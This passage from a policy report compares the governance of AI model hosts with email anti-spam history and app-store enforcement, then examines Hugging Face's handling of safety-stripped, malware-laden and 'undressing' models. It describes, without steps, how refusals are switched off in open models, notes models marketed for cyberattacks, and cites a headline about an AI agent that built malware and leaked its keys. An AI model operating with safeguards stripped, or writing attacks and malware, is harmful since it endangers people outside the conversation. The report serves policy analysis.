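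A blocked host might also return under a new name, as harassers do in the fediverse. IFTAS expects more social media servers to respond by approving newcomers before connecting to them. If businesses adopted that rule for agents, a fraudulent host could no longer escape a block by changing its name. But an honest person running an agent on a home computer would also be unknown to the garage and might have to use a large commercial host to get a booking.

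## How did independent mail servers come to refuse spam?

Email is an older and much larger network of independent operators than the fediverse. Anyone can run a mail server, and each operator decides which messages to accept. In the 1990s most servers accepted nearly everything. Today the big mailbox companies reject bulk mail if the sender has not proved which domain it comes from. The change took more than 25 years, and most of the pressure came from the people who received the spam.

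### Why strangers could use one another's servers

Servers exchange mail through a protocol called SMTP, which Jonathan Postel defined in 1982. According to a history of SMTP on CircleID, the internet then consisted mostly of military sites, universities and corporate laboratories, few enough for everyone to recognise everyone else. Connections often failed, so the design put reliability ahead of security. Many operators ran their servers as open relays, which forward mail from anyone to anyone. If a user's own server broke down, another would carry the message.

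Around 1997 a company named Cyber Promotions began sending advertisements on a huge scale, according to *The return of the open relays* (2013) by Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks spammers and publishes lists of them. Administrators around the world blocked the company's own servers, so it sent its mail through other people's open relays instead. It pushed many thousands of messages through each one, often leaving the owner no capacity for legitimate mail, and kept changing relays so that nobody could block them in advance. Other spammers copied the method.

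### The first blocklists

In 1997 two software engineers, Dave Rand and Paul Vixie, began keeping a list of addresses that had sent them spam. It became the Realtime Blackhole List of the Mail Abuse Prevention System, or MAPS (Levine, 2010, *DNS Blacklists and Whitelists*). The first version went to network routers, which dropped all traffic from a listed address, including web pages. Vixie (2008), in *History Question*, credits a colleague, Eric Ziegast, with the version that came into wide use. Ziegast thought blocking all traffic was excessive when rejecting email would do, and in October 1997 he put the list into the DNS, the internet's directory of names and addresses.

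Mail servers still query blocklists in this way. Suppose a server at the address 192.0.2.99 tries to deliver a message. The receiving server reverses the order of the numbers to get 99.2.0.192, adds the blocklist's domain name and looks up the result in the DNS. If an entry exists, the sender is on the list. A second entry may give the reason. The receiving server can then refuse the connection or count the listing toward a spam score.

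A small list could put pressure on a large sender. In June 1998 MAPS listed Microsoft's MSN mail servers for three and a half days. It had blocked the company once before. Vixie (1998) recounts in *RBL Update* that Microsoft first moved its mail relays to different addresses. Vixie and Rand had no authority over Microsoft, but administrators who trusted their judgement had configured their own servers to follow the list.

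### How the open relays closed

Several blocklists specialised in open relays. *Stealth Blocking* (Rand, 2001) describes the fairly demanding standard of evidence for MAPS's relay list. Someone had to report the relay and supply a sample of spam that had passed through it. MAPS then sent a test message through the server, and listed the server only if the message came back. To get off the list, the owner had to stop relaying.

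Owners had a strong reason to comply, because a listing also stopped their legitimate mail. Many learned that they were running an open relay only when other servers began rejecting their messages. In the mailing-list thread *A method to eliminate spam* (2003), Daniel Feenberg argued that this process did not need universal agreement, because even stubborn owners would eventually close their relays if enough sites used a blocklist. He called the result a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing course alone.

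Software defaults mattered as well. In September 1997 a member of a network operators' mailing list guessed that 95% of sites would relay mail for strangers as long as Microsoft's software and sendmail, a widely used mail program, came with relaying switched on. They also guessed that reversing the default would reverse the figure. Vixie (1997), in *BGP blackholing spam*, replied that he had already asked sendmail's author, Eric Allman, to switch relaying off by default. Developers later changed their defaults, so even a careless administrator's server would refuse to relay for strangers.

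*Allowing Relaying in SMTP* (Hoffman, 2002) describes five surveys by the Internet Mail Consortium, a trade association, each covering 500 mail servers. To test whether a server would relay mail, a program tried to send a message to itself through it.

| Date of survey | Servers that relayed the message |
|---|---|
| January 1998 | 51.8% |
| July 1998 | 36.4% |
| July 1999 | 17.6% |
| January 2001 | 6.4% |
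| August 2002 | under 1% (2 servers) |

The survey probably makes the clean-up look faster than it was. Hoffman drew the servers from addresses on the consortium's mailing lists, whose subscribers were likely to know more about email than most people. Spamhaus reports that the number of active open relays kept growing through 2001 and levelled off in 2002 at 200,000 to 250,000 before falling.

The amount of spam rose throughout. Hoffman concluded that the amount did not depend on the number of open relays. A spammer needs only a few at a time, so even if only 1% of the world's mail servers were open relays, they could carry a great deal of spam. The surveys cannot show how much worse the problem would have been if the closed relays had stayed open. But spammers had alternatives, and during 2003 they moved to open proxies (another kind of badly secured server) and to ordinary computers they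 had infected with viruses.

Governments got involved late, and only by asking operators to cooperate. In May 2003, American agencies and officials from Australia, Canada and Japan wrote to the operators of more than 1,000 mail servers to warn them about open relays. Running one was not illegal, as a lawyer at the US Federal Trade Commission confirmed in a CNET article quoted in *News Article* (Shafranovich, 2003). John Gilmore, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, thought that banning open relays would do more harm than good and might lead internet providers to impose other restrictions. Open relays had real uses, such as letting travellers send mail from someone else's network.

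By 2005 or 2006 open relays were no longer an important source of spam, and most of the blocklists devoted to them shut down. Some relays later reappeared, and Spamhaus listed about 4,000 in 2012 and 2013. Most of the new ones resulted from placing a security device in front of a properly configured mail server. The device passed on messages from outside, and the server treated them as internal mail because they came from a trusted machine. The combination could be open to abuse even when each part was sound. Hosts of AI models can make the same kind of mistake when they combine a model, a filter and tools from different suppliers.

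### What happened when McColo went offline

Blocking one address at a time became less effective once spammers were using botnets, which are groups of infected computers that a criminal controls remotely. Each computer in a botnet may send only a little of the spam. Far fewer machines controlled the botnets, and many of them were at McColo, a hosting company in California.

Complaints to McColo had been ineffective. The Washington Post showed the results of an investigation to Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric, the two companies that connected McColo to the internet (Clayton, 2009, *How much did shutting down McColo help?*). Both withdrew their services, and McColo went offline on 11 November 2008. Six major botnets lost contact with their controllers.

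Spam fell as soon as McColo was disconnected. Google's *2008* (2009) reports a 70% drop in spam in the mail that its business filtering service handled. Spamhaus saw attempted deliveries fall by about 60%, and noted that other reports ranged from 5% to 90%. It suspected that the lowest figures came from places that counted spam only after blocklists had removed most of it. When McColo regained a connection for a few hours through another network, Telia, the infected computers started sending spam again, which is good evidence that the disconnection had caused the drop.

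Spam stayed below its old level for about four months. Volumes began to climb after two weeks, according to Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009). By late January, Google's count had risen 156% from its low point, which would put it at about 77% of the old level. Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009) dates the full recovery to the second half of March. Google suspected that spammers were building sturdier botnets that each sent less spam, or limiting their volume to avoid exposing another hosting company.

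Clayton's own data, from a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers, show that receivers did not all benefit equally. Blocklists had already been catching much of the spam from McColo's botnets, so the number of messages they stopped fell by more than total spam did. The provider had also been discarding up to 900,000 messages a day sent to nonexistent addresses, and that number fell to about 50,000 after McColo was disconnected. Much of the spam that disappeared had therefore been easy to stop.

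### The banks behind the spam

Most efforts against spam had concentrated on how messages were delivered or blocked. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) instead studied what a spammer needs to make money. They collected nearly a billion web links from spam between August and October 2010, followed them to shops selling medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software, and placed more than 100 orders.

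One order shows how widely the business was spread. A botnet delivered an advertisement for Viagra with a link to a Russian domain name. The directory server for that name was in China, the shop's website was hosted in Brazil, and the payment page was hosted in Turkey. A bank in Azerbaijan took the money. Ten days later the pills arrived from Chennai, India.

A defender could try to break this chain at any point, but some parts were much easier to replace than others. Domain names could cost less than a dollar each in bulk. Thousands of companies rented out web servers, and criminals also had millions of hijacked machines. Banks were scarcer. Levchenko and colleagues found that only 13 banks received the money from the 76 purchases with usable payment records, and that three banks handled payments for over 95% of the goods the spam advertised. A shop that lost its bank had to persuade another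 to accept a risky customer, which took time and paperwork.

The 95% figure depends on the assumption that every site in a sales network used the same bank. The test purchases supported this with only two exceptions. The study also covered only spam that sells something by credit card. Fraudsters who phish for passwords don't need a merchant account, so closing merchant accounts would not stop them.

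At the time nobody had tested whether cutting off the banks would work. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) could study this in *Priceless* because brand owners had begun making test purchases and sending the evidence to Visa and MasterCard, which then identified each seller's bank and asked it to act. Visa also tightened its rules in June 2011 and increased its fines. The researchers tracked 40 sales networks over two years. A focused campaign devastated card sales of counterfeit software. Less careful efforts against online pharmacies did less damage, though some networks closed and others turned to riskier ways of taking payment.

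This worked better than closing websites partly because a bank is harder to replace than a domain name. McCoy and colleagues estimate that a seller could replace a suspended domain name within minutes for a few dollars. Replacing a bank could take weeks, and losing one could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, because banks commonly hold back a tenth of a risky merchant's revenue for three to six months and may keep it. Payment companies were later able to pressure Civitai because it, too, depended on them.

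### Proving where a message comes from

Blocklists identify a sending machine, but SMTP does not check the name in a message's "From" line, so a fraudster can write a bank's name there. Three standards now deal with this problem, each making up for a weakness in the one before.

SPF (Sender Policy Framework) is a public list, published in the DNS, of the servers allowed to send mail for a domain. When a message arrives, the receiving server looks up the list for the domain in the message's return address and checks whether the sending machine is on it. Most readers never see this return address. A fraudster can use their own domain there, pass the check, and still put a bank's name in the visible "From" line. Honest mail can also fail the check when someone forwards it, because the forwarding server is not on the original sender's list.

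With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the bank's server uses a secret key to add a digital signature to each message, and the bank publishes the matching public key in the DNS. The receiver uses the public key to confirm that the named domain signed the message and that nobody has changed the signed parts. The signature usually survives forwarding. But a fraudster can sign with their own domain's key, so a valid signature does not mean the visible sender is genuine.

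DMARC requires the domain in the "From" line, which the reader sees, to match the domain that passed SPF or DKIM, a condition called alignment. The fraudster's message fails because the "From" line shows the bank's domain but a different domain passed the checks. The bank also publishes a policy on whether receivers should do nothing about messages that fail, treat them as suspicious, or reject them. Google's *Top 10 Gmail sender issues* advises senders to confirm that SPF and DKIM work for their legitimate mail before adding a DMARC policy, since a mistake could cause receivers to reject that mail.

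The three standards make a domain name hard for others to forge, so receivers can judge a domain by the mail it has sent before. They don't show whether the sender is honest, because a spammer can buy a domain, set up all three correctly and send authenticated spam.

### The bulk-sender rules

For years authentication was largely voluntary. In February 2024 Google began requiring it of bulk senders, meaning anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* explains that the count covers a whole domain, so two departments that each send 2,500 messages reach the threshold together. A sender who reaches it once is permanently classed as a bulk sender.

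Google's *Email sender guidelines* require these senders to use both SPF and DKIM, and to align the "From" domain with at least one of them. They also need a DMARC policy, but it can be the weakest one, in which the sender asks receivers to do nothing. Marketing messages must let people unsubscribe with one click. Senders should keep their user-reported spam rate below 0.1% and never let it reach 0.3%.

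Google may reject unauthenticated messages or send them to spam. If a sender's complaint rate goes above 0.3%, its messages become less likely to reach the inbox, and Google stops helping it with delivery problems until the rate has stayed below that level for seven consecutive days. Google planned to begin rejecting some non-compliant mail in April 2024, and it stepped up enforcement in November 2025.

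Yahoo introduced its requirements at the same time as Google, also for senders of more than 5,000 messages a day, according to the compliance guide *Google and Yahoo Bulk Sender Requirements*. Microsoft followed with similar rules in May 2025. A business with customers on all three services could hardly ignore their rules. Setting up authentication for Gmail also completed much of the work for the other two, which resembles Vogel's California effect.

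### Who pays for the defences

An administrator who uses a blocklist gives the list's operator some control over which mail the server accepts. Levine warns that badly chosen lists can block mail that users want. Some operators have closed a list by adding every address on the internet to it, so that any server still using it would refuse all mail. A critic's essay, *The Spam Problem*, defines a blocklist as a system for rejecting mail on "an unknown entity's unknown criteria". Later best-practice guidance addressed some of these complaints. Virus Bulletin's *New RFC describes best practices for running DNS-based lists* (2012) reports that the guidance advises operators to publish their criteria and respond quickly to removal requests, and administrators to avoid lists that charge for removal.

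Wrongly listed senders can also go to court. In the best-known case, e360 Insight, an email marketing company in Illinois, sued Spamhaus in 2006 for listing it as a spammer. Spamhaus, which was based in Britain, first answered the claim and then stopped defending itself, so the court ruled for e360 by default, without deciding whether the listing was justified. It awarded e360 $11,715,000. An appeals court let the ruling stand but ordered a proper inquiry into the damages. During that inquiry, e360 raised its estimate of its losses to $135 million, then cut it to $122 million.

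The trial judge awarded e360 $27,002. In Hamilton (2011), *e360 Insight, et al v. Spamhaus Project*, the appeals court reduced this to three dollars because e360 had calculated its lost revenue instead of its lost profit. The court observed that Spamhaus blocked no email itself and only supplied a list that internet providers chose to use. But it never decided whether the listing was fair or lawful, since Spamhaus had already lost on that point by default. The small final award could reassure a volunteer who publishes a list of permissive AI hosts, but the five years of litigation probably would not.

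Power over email has also shifted toward Google. In 1998 a list run by two engineers could interrupt Microsoft's mail. Now Google can set a complaint limit for every large sender, decide when to enforce it and change the terms without anyone else's consent. Smaller senders are exempt from the bulk rules but must still authenticate their mail, according to the guide *Google and Yahoo Email Sender Requirements*. A club that runs its own server and fails Google's checks may be unable to reach any member with a Gmail address, while Google loses very little if it wrongly refuses the club's newsletter.

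### Does the comparison hold for AI hosts?

Email's defences work because every unwanted message has to reach a server that can refuse it. The receiver is harmed by spam, sees the evidence and can act without asking the sender's host. But an AI model's answer goes to the person who asked for it, who usually wants it. If that person is a fraudster or is planning an attack, the victim never deals with the model's host and has nothing to refuse at that stage.

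Some harmful output later passes through a system with its own defences, though instructions for making a poison do not. If a fraudster uses a permissive host to write phishing emails, the victim's mail server can still check the sending domain, consult blocklists and limit the volume, whichever model wrote the text.

Email is also usable with a filter that stops only 99% of spam, and Google's rules allow a few complaints per thousand messages. The same failure rate would be unacceptable for AI models where one dangerous answer is enough to cause serious harm.

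A blocklist of AI hosts would also be harder to compile. MAPS could demand a sample of the spam and then test the relay. Testers can send harmful requests to an inference provider that sells access to the public, but not to a self-hoster's private machine. Even a well-researched list would put no more pressure on a permissive host than defederation would.

Email offers a better precedent for AI servers that strangers can use without the owner's knowledge. The exposed Ollama machines that SentinelLABS found resemble open relays, since many of their owners probably left them open by mistake and gain nothing from the strangers who use them. Ollama's default setting is already safe, like the defaults that helped close the relays. But an owner who changes it gets nothing like the bounced mail that alerted relay owners to their mistake. An internet provider could send a warning, or network owners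 could refuse to carry traffic to machines that stay open.

The McColo and bank cases suggest looking for whatever a harmful service cannot easily replace. A large model needs expensive processors, so a commercial host that lost its data centre might take longer to recover than a spammer who had to move some control software. But the model's weights would survive elsewhere, and a small model can run on a desktop computer.

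### Signatures for AI agents

AI agents that visit websites are the closest parallel to email, because the receiving site can refuse them, as the garage could refuse fraudulent bookings. But a program can currently usually claim any identity in the text it sends with a request.

Web Bot Auth is an effort to replace such claims with signatures, much as DKIM did for email. According to the glossary entry *Web Bot Auth*, the agent's operator creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one at a standard location on its website. The agent signs parts of each request with the secret key. The site, or a company that filters its traffic, fetches the public key and checks the signature. A companion proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards, adds a machine-readable card on which operators can state an agent's purpose and expected request rate.

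The standard was still unfinished in autumn 2026, although the IETF's working group had aimed to submit its specifications for approval by the end of April, according to the blog post *web-bot-auth*. In August, a draft from the group replaced an earlier proposal, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), by Thibault Meunier of Cloudflare and Sandor Major of Google. The September version, the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026), was also a draft. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, already checks these signatures.

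A valid signature identifies the operator but does not show whether it can be trusted, as the company TinyFish points out in its newsletter. The signature also does not show which model the agent uses or whether someone has removed its safeguards. Sites would still need to learn which operators behave well.

Authentication is also harder to require on the web than in email. A mail server can require every bulk sender to authenticate because all honest senders can do so, but a website cannot refuse all unsigned traffic because people's browsers do not sign their requests in this way. A fraudulent agent can therefore omit the signature and imitate a person using a browser. Unless a site has another way to tell people from machines, signatures are likely to be more useful for admitting known agents than for catching dishonest ones.

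If most sites let Cloudflare or a few similar companies decide which keys to trust, those companies could gain the kind of power over self-hosters' agents that Google has over small mail servers.

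## What can app stores and model hubs enforce?

Apple and Google have more power over app developers than email providers have over senders, because they control both the app store and, to different degrees, the phone. Model hubs also list other people's software under their own rules, but they don't control the computers that run it. At best, a hub could therefore enforce its rules roughly as well as an app store does, and even app stores miss many violations.

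### How a store governs developers

Before developers can submit an app, Apple and Google require them to open an account, pay a fee and prove who they are, which makes it harder for someone they have expelled to return under a new name. Apple then uses automated scans and human reviewers to check each app and update before listing it. By its own figures, it rejected more than 1.9 million submissions in 2024, roughly a quarter of those it reviewed.

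Both companies can later remove an app or close the developer's account. A removed app usually stays on phones that already have it, but the developer can no longer update it through the store.

Apple and Google differ most in how much they control installation. An iPhone runs only software with a digital signature that Apple recognises, and in most countries ordinary users can get signed apps only from Apple's store. Android users can also install apps from other stores and from websites, after some warnings. A developer expelled by Google can therefore still reach most Android users, while one expelled by Apple can usually offer iPhone users only a website.

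### Gab and Parler

Apple rejected the app of Gab, the far-right social network, in 2016 and again in January 2017. Google carried the app until August 2017, then removed it for breaking Google's rules on hate speech. Gab kept its permissive rules, and its users kept reaching it through their browsers, much as they did after other social media servers blocked it.

Parler, a rival popular with supporters of Donald Trump, gave in to pressure from Google, Apple and Amazon. Google suspended its app on 8 January 2021, two days after the attack on the US Capitol. Apple gave Parler 24 hours to produce a plan for moderating violent posts and removed the app the next day. Amazon then stopped hosting Parler's service, which took it offline until February.

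Parler returned to Apple's store in May 2021 with a version that hid posts its software had labelled as hate, though people could still read them on Parler's website. Like Civitai, Parler met a powerful company's demands in one place and kept its looser rules elsewhere. Google did not restore the app until September 2022, but Android users could install it from Parler's website in the meantime, so Parler needed Google less than it needed Apple.

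A store can therefore change a developer's rules if the developer wants access badly enough, though the change may apply only in that store.

### The "nudify" apps

Apple and Google both ban apps that turn ordinary photographs of people into nude or sexualised ones. In January 2026, the Tech Transparency Project, a research group, found 55 such apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's, according to the Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2026). Android Authority reports that 38 were in both stores, which makes 64 different apps.

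Google and Apple began removing apps only after the group shared its list. Google removed 31, by Android Authority's count. Apple said it had removed 28, according to Apple World Today's *Apple and Google’s app stores continue to host dozens of ‘nudify’ apps* (2026), though other reports put the number at 24 or 25. Apple later restored two, according to a Verge report republished by techyes (2026).

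The group searched again that spring, using new accounts and seven search terms. About 40% of the apps in the results could show women nude or scantily clad, according to IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans*. The Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design* reports that Apple and Google also helped people find such apps by running advertisements for them in some search results and suggesting further search terms through autocomplete. The apps had 483 million downloads and more than $122 million in lifetime revenue, and 31 had ratings that made them available to minors. After inquiries about the report, Apple removed another 15 and Google seven.

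The download figure overstates the number of people who made such images, because one of the search terms was "face swap" and many people use face-swapping apps for jokes. Reviewers miss these apps partly because the apps have other uses too. An app that advertises costume changes may undress people if the user asks. A developer who processes the pictures on a remote server can also change what the app does after Apple has approved it.

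Commercial interests may also have made enforcement uneven. Apple and Google take a share of the apps' revenue, according to Engadget's *Apple and Google reportedly still offer dozens of AI ‘nudify’ apps* (2026). Apple World Today reports that Apple threatened to remove Grok over sexualised deepfakes but did not do so. Elon Musk's company, which makes Grok, has much more bargaining power than a small developer whose app Apple deletes. This doesn't prove that either store enforced its rules less strictly for money, but a lack of technical control probably doesn't explain the unevenness, since the companies were able to remove dozens of apps within days of receiving a list.

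### One basic check for several stores

The European Union has forced Apple to separate its security checks from its content rules. The Digital Markets Act, which limits how the largest technology companies treat their rivals, has required Apple to allow other companies' app stores on iPhones in the EU since March 2024. A new law in Japan led Apple to do the same there in December 2025.

Each rival store decides what content to allow, but every app must pass a basic check that Apple calls notarisation. Apple scans the app for malware, and human reviewers check that it works and does roughly what its developer claims. Apple then signs the app, and iPhones will not install apps without this signature. Apple's stricter rules on subjects such as pornography apply only in its own store.

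This arrangement is close to a shared floor, a minimum set of safety rules that everyone keeps, whatever they add locally.

People have objected to notarisation for opposite reasons. In July 2024 the games company Epic said that Apple had twice refused to notarise its rival store because some buttons and labels looked too much like Apple's. Apple approved the store within days, but the dispute shows how a company that runs a shared check could use it to hinder competitors. Apple, by contrast, thinks the check allows too much. When the store AltStore PAL began offering a pornography app in February 2025, Apple complained that European rules obliged it to allow an app it would never offer in its own store.

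The second objection matters more for hosts of AI models. Notarisation mainly protects the person who installs the app, and it can stay narrow because most people agree that malware is bad. Shared minimum rules for models would have to protect other people from what a user does with the answers, and hosts disagree much more about what those rules should forbid.

### Checking the developer instead of the app

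Google has set a different minimum requirement for apps from outside its store. In August 2025 it announced that developers of all apps on certified Android phones, which come with Google's services, would have to verify their identity. They must give a legal name, address, email address and phone number, and some must upload an official identity document. Google compared this to an airport ID check, which is separate from the bag search.

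Google scheduled the rule to start in September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, and to expand to other countries from 2027. It justified the change with its own finding that apps from the open internet contained over 50 times more malware than apps in its store. When Google blocks a criminal's app, the criminal can currently release another under a new name within hours, but under the new rule they would also need a new identity.

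F-Droid, a volunteer-run catalogue of free Android apps, replied that the rule would end the project in its present form. It said it could not make its many independent developers register with Google, and could not register their apps for them. Other critics worried about people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as the developer of an app for dissidents.

Google partly relaxed its position in November 2025, when it promised a way for experienced users to install unverified apps. The version it described the following March includes a one-day wait, intended to stop fraudsters who keep a victim on the phone and talk them through an installation. The wait may protect a frightened user, but a determined one can still install the app a day later, so it affects who installs unverified apps more than which apps they can install.

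Model hubs could adopt Google's identity check without judging any model's contents. The Drexel study found that a few accounts receive most downloads of safety-stripped models, so a hub could cover most of those downloads by verifying only a few people. But Google's rule works because phones block unregistered apps. An uploader unwilling to give one hub a name could use another, and the downloaded file would run just as well.

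### What Hugging Face forbids

Hugging Face does not review uploads the way Apple reviews apps. But it works with a security company that scans models for malicious code, and users can see the results before downloading, according to *Hugging Face*, a guide from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator.

Its content policy bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", according to ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*. It also bans sexual material involving minors, intimate images made without consent, and content that attempts to transmit or generate malicious code. Before uploading a model, users must take appropriate steps to minimise the risk of someone using it to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material.

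Hugging Face can respond to a violation by removing the content, disabling access to it, or suspending the account. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face may unrank Content* records that it can also "unrank" content. Hugging Face reserves the right to moderate other kinds of material if developments in AI create new risks. Anyone can report a model, but Hugging Face's *Moderation* page says that a report opens a public discussion. This may discourage people who fear the uploader.

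The policy is hard to apply because it depends on what a model was "designed" to do. A model stripped of its safeguards will help write malware, but it will also answer a novelist's question about poison, so its maker can say that it was designed for neither purpose in particular.

GitHub, a site where programmers share code, deals with a similar problem by examining projects in context, including how people market them. Its rules on AI tools cover projects designed to make intimate images of people without their consent, as well as projects that encourage or suggest doing so. GitHub deliberately allows security research code that could serve either attackers or defenders, and restricts it only in rare cases of very widespread abuse.

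### What Hugging Face removed in 2026

In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article in the AI publication Transformer. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* gives a similar count of over 6,000 models altered by one popular technique, up from about 600 in 2024. A year earlier, the Drexel study had counted more models than either source, but it used a wider set of search terms.

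In early October, Hugging Face took down a model whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. The same uploader's other safety-stripped models stayed up. One of them, based on the same original model, was available to anyone who accepted certain conditions. The uploader claimed it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests in tests. Stokel-Walker also found models from other uploaders that were openly marketed for attacks. The makers of one said they had tested it by using it to generate working ransomware.

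Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one such model and left others. It may simply act on the reports it receives. The October case might suggest that it acts on a model's name rather than on what the model can do, but that would not explain why other openly marketed models stayed up. If it does decide based on marketing, an uploader can comply by giving the same weights a blander name.

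Earlier cases were also inconsistent. When Transformer reported sexual deepfake models of celebrities to Hugging Face in July 2025, the company removed only some of them, as described in Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*.

Hugging Face acts faster against models that contain malware. On 24 November 2026, the security company JFrog found a program for stealing passwords and keys in one repository, and Hugging Face disabled it and 12 others the same day, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). Two days later, another researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories and found only five malicious ones. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Hugging Face disabled those too, after people had downloaded them 2,428 times.

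Infected models are easier to judge than safety-stripped ones. A scanner can check a file for a hidden Windows program, and nobody argues that such a program has a legitimate use. The victims are also Hugging Face's own users, while a safety-stripped model mostly endangers people who have never visited the site. Even so, one of the five infected models was still available on Ollama when Faisal wrote about them.

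### Tools that run on Hugging Face's machines

Hugging Face has much more control over Spaces, which are small applications that run on its own cloud service. Visitors can use them in a browser without downloading anything. Hugging Face is a host here as well as a hub, so it can stop the service by switching off the Space.

Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) audited these applications in *Unmoderated by Design* for AI Forensics, a European non-profit. They gave the models behind the most prominent image-editing Spaces an AI-generated picture of a woman and a plain six-word request to undress her. Seven of the top nine complied, according to Stan (2026) in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*. In a separate review of nearly 500 Spaces, only 3% showed any evidence of checking the output and none checked the request, according to a letter to Hugging Face published by the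 US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026).

The researchers also set up their own Spaces to see what people would ask for. AI Forensics reports that 73% of the requests they monitored were sexual, and 83% of those were to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. That is about 61% of all requests. Among the sexual requests to alter a person, 95% targeted women and 6.7% targeted a minor.

Bouchaud and Semenzin acknowledge that they relied partly on an AI model to classify the results, and they did not cover private Spaces. Visitors to a few test applications may also not be typical of Hugging Face's users. But the lack of checks is harder to excuse than the spread of downloaded models, because Hugging Face could filter requests on its own machines. Some of its inaction is therefore due to policy or money rather than technical limits.

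### A hub does not control the computer

Once someone has downloaded a model, the hub has much less control over it than an app store has over an app. Apple can stop an iPhone from installing an unsigned app, but Hugging Face cannot stop a desktop computer from loading a model file, even after deleting it from the hub.

Models still reach users through relatively few hubs. Kamachee and colleagues estimate that the models used for sexual deepfake videos come from tens of developers and pass through tens of distribution platforms, while thousands of people modify them and millions use them. A rule for every distribution platform would be far easier to enforce than a rule for every user. However, the platforms have no common rule, and a model deleted from one can reappear on another, as models deleted from Civitai did.

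The program that runs the model would be a closer equivalent of the phone, because it could check for an approved signature before loading any weights. But popular programs for this are open source, so anyone could delete the check and share the altered version. A check inside the processor would be much harder to remove, but it would not affect chips already sold. It would also give the chipmaker a say over every model anyone runs, including the private models of hospitals and law firms.

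On 3 September 2026 Nvidia, which makes most of the processors used for AI, announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face, the largest model hub, for about $12.9 billion. *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026) reports that the hub has more than 18 million users and 3 million models. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promises that it will stay open to every model builder and that nobody will need Nvidia's chips to use it. A check that tied models to approved hardware would be hard to reconcile with that promise.

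The purchase could also affect moderation in less dramatic ways. Huang said that Nvidia's resources could help improve the platform's safety and model evaluation, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face for 12.93 bln USD* (2026). Nvidia, as a very large company, also has more to lose from a scandal than Hugging Face did alone. But it sells the hardware that people buy to run open models, so it has little commercial reason to reduce the number of models available.

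### Does removal help?

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that the availability of safety-stripped models was "a natural magnet for the bad guys". Determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but ready-made versions save everyone else from having to do so. The potential harm has also grown. In September 2026 Anthropic found that one open-weight model could write working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. When researchers removed its safeguards, the model complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests.

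The developer of a tool for removing safeguards disagreed, telling Stokel-Walker that the process merely turns a model into "an answering machine" and claiming that most demand comes from legitimate research. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Transformer article, reports that Woodward partly accepts this argument because security professionals can use unrestricted models to investigate flaws. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits do not outweigh the risks, and points out that people who release a model lose control of it.

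Flick's point about lost control also means that removal has limits, and it is a better argument for stopping an upload than for deleting it months later. Researchers can benefit without a one-click download for everybody. A security team that can defend a company's network can probably remove a model's safeguards itself, or apply for access to a copy that someone else has prepared. A volunteer or student may not be able to do either, so removal would still hurt some honest users.

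Andrew Arditi, one of the researchers who discovered how to switch off refusals by altering a small part of a model, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn". He said he wants people to be able to customise a model without removing all its safeguards, as a middle course between models that only the developer controls and models with almost no restrictions. A hub could support this by allowing a version that discusses malware in detail but still refuses to help with biological weapons. But the hub would have to test such models itself, because the uploader's description is not reliable evidence of what they refuse.

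### What a hub gains by making copies harder to find

The app stores' experience with "nudify" apps suggests that search results and advertisements matter almost as much as whether an app is available. Without deleting a model, a hub can leave it out of search results and lists of popular downloads, or require users to log in and accept conditions before they can access it. According to its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, Hugging Face already lets uploaders attach a "Not For All Audiences" tag, though the tag is meant to spare people violent and sexual content they did not ask for.

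Like deletion, these measures would mostly hinder casual users. Nobody seems to have published download counts from before and after a hub unranked a model, so the size of the effect is unknown. The closest evidence comes from Civitai, which deleted at least 50,000 image models of real people after it changed its rules, about ten times as many as 404 Media found on Hugging Face. Others probably survive elsewhere, but a particular one would have been harder to find.

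Deleting a large model also ends a subsidy, because the hub normally pays to store and deliver the file. At an illustrative price of five cents per gigabyte, 1,000 downloads of a 500 GB model would cost $25,000. File-sharing networks can spread that cost among the downloaders, but they tend to be slower and depend on volunteers who stay online. The same number of downloads of a 5 GB model would cost $250, which a hobbyist could afford. Removal is therefore likely to work best on the largest models, which are also the most capable and the hardest to modify at home.

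Hiding models makes them harder to study. Stokel-Walker could count 6,500 safety-stripped models only because their makers had labelled them. If Hugging Face began deleting models with such labels, uploaders would soon choose vaguer names, just as spammers learned to avoid words that triggered filters. Casual users, researchers and the hub's own moderators would all struggle to find the models. Requiring users to log in and state a purpose avoids some of this, because the model keeps its accurate label and the hub records who downloaded it.

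## Can a marketplace hold hosts to their promises?

A model hub loses control of a file once someone downloads it, but a routing marketplace decides where to send each request, so it can stop sending customers to a host at any time. This gives the marketplace power over commercial hosts, provided they need its customers and it can find out what they do with the requests.

### How a marketplace chooses a host

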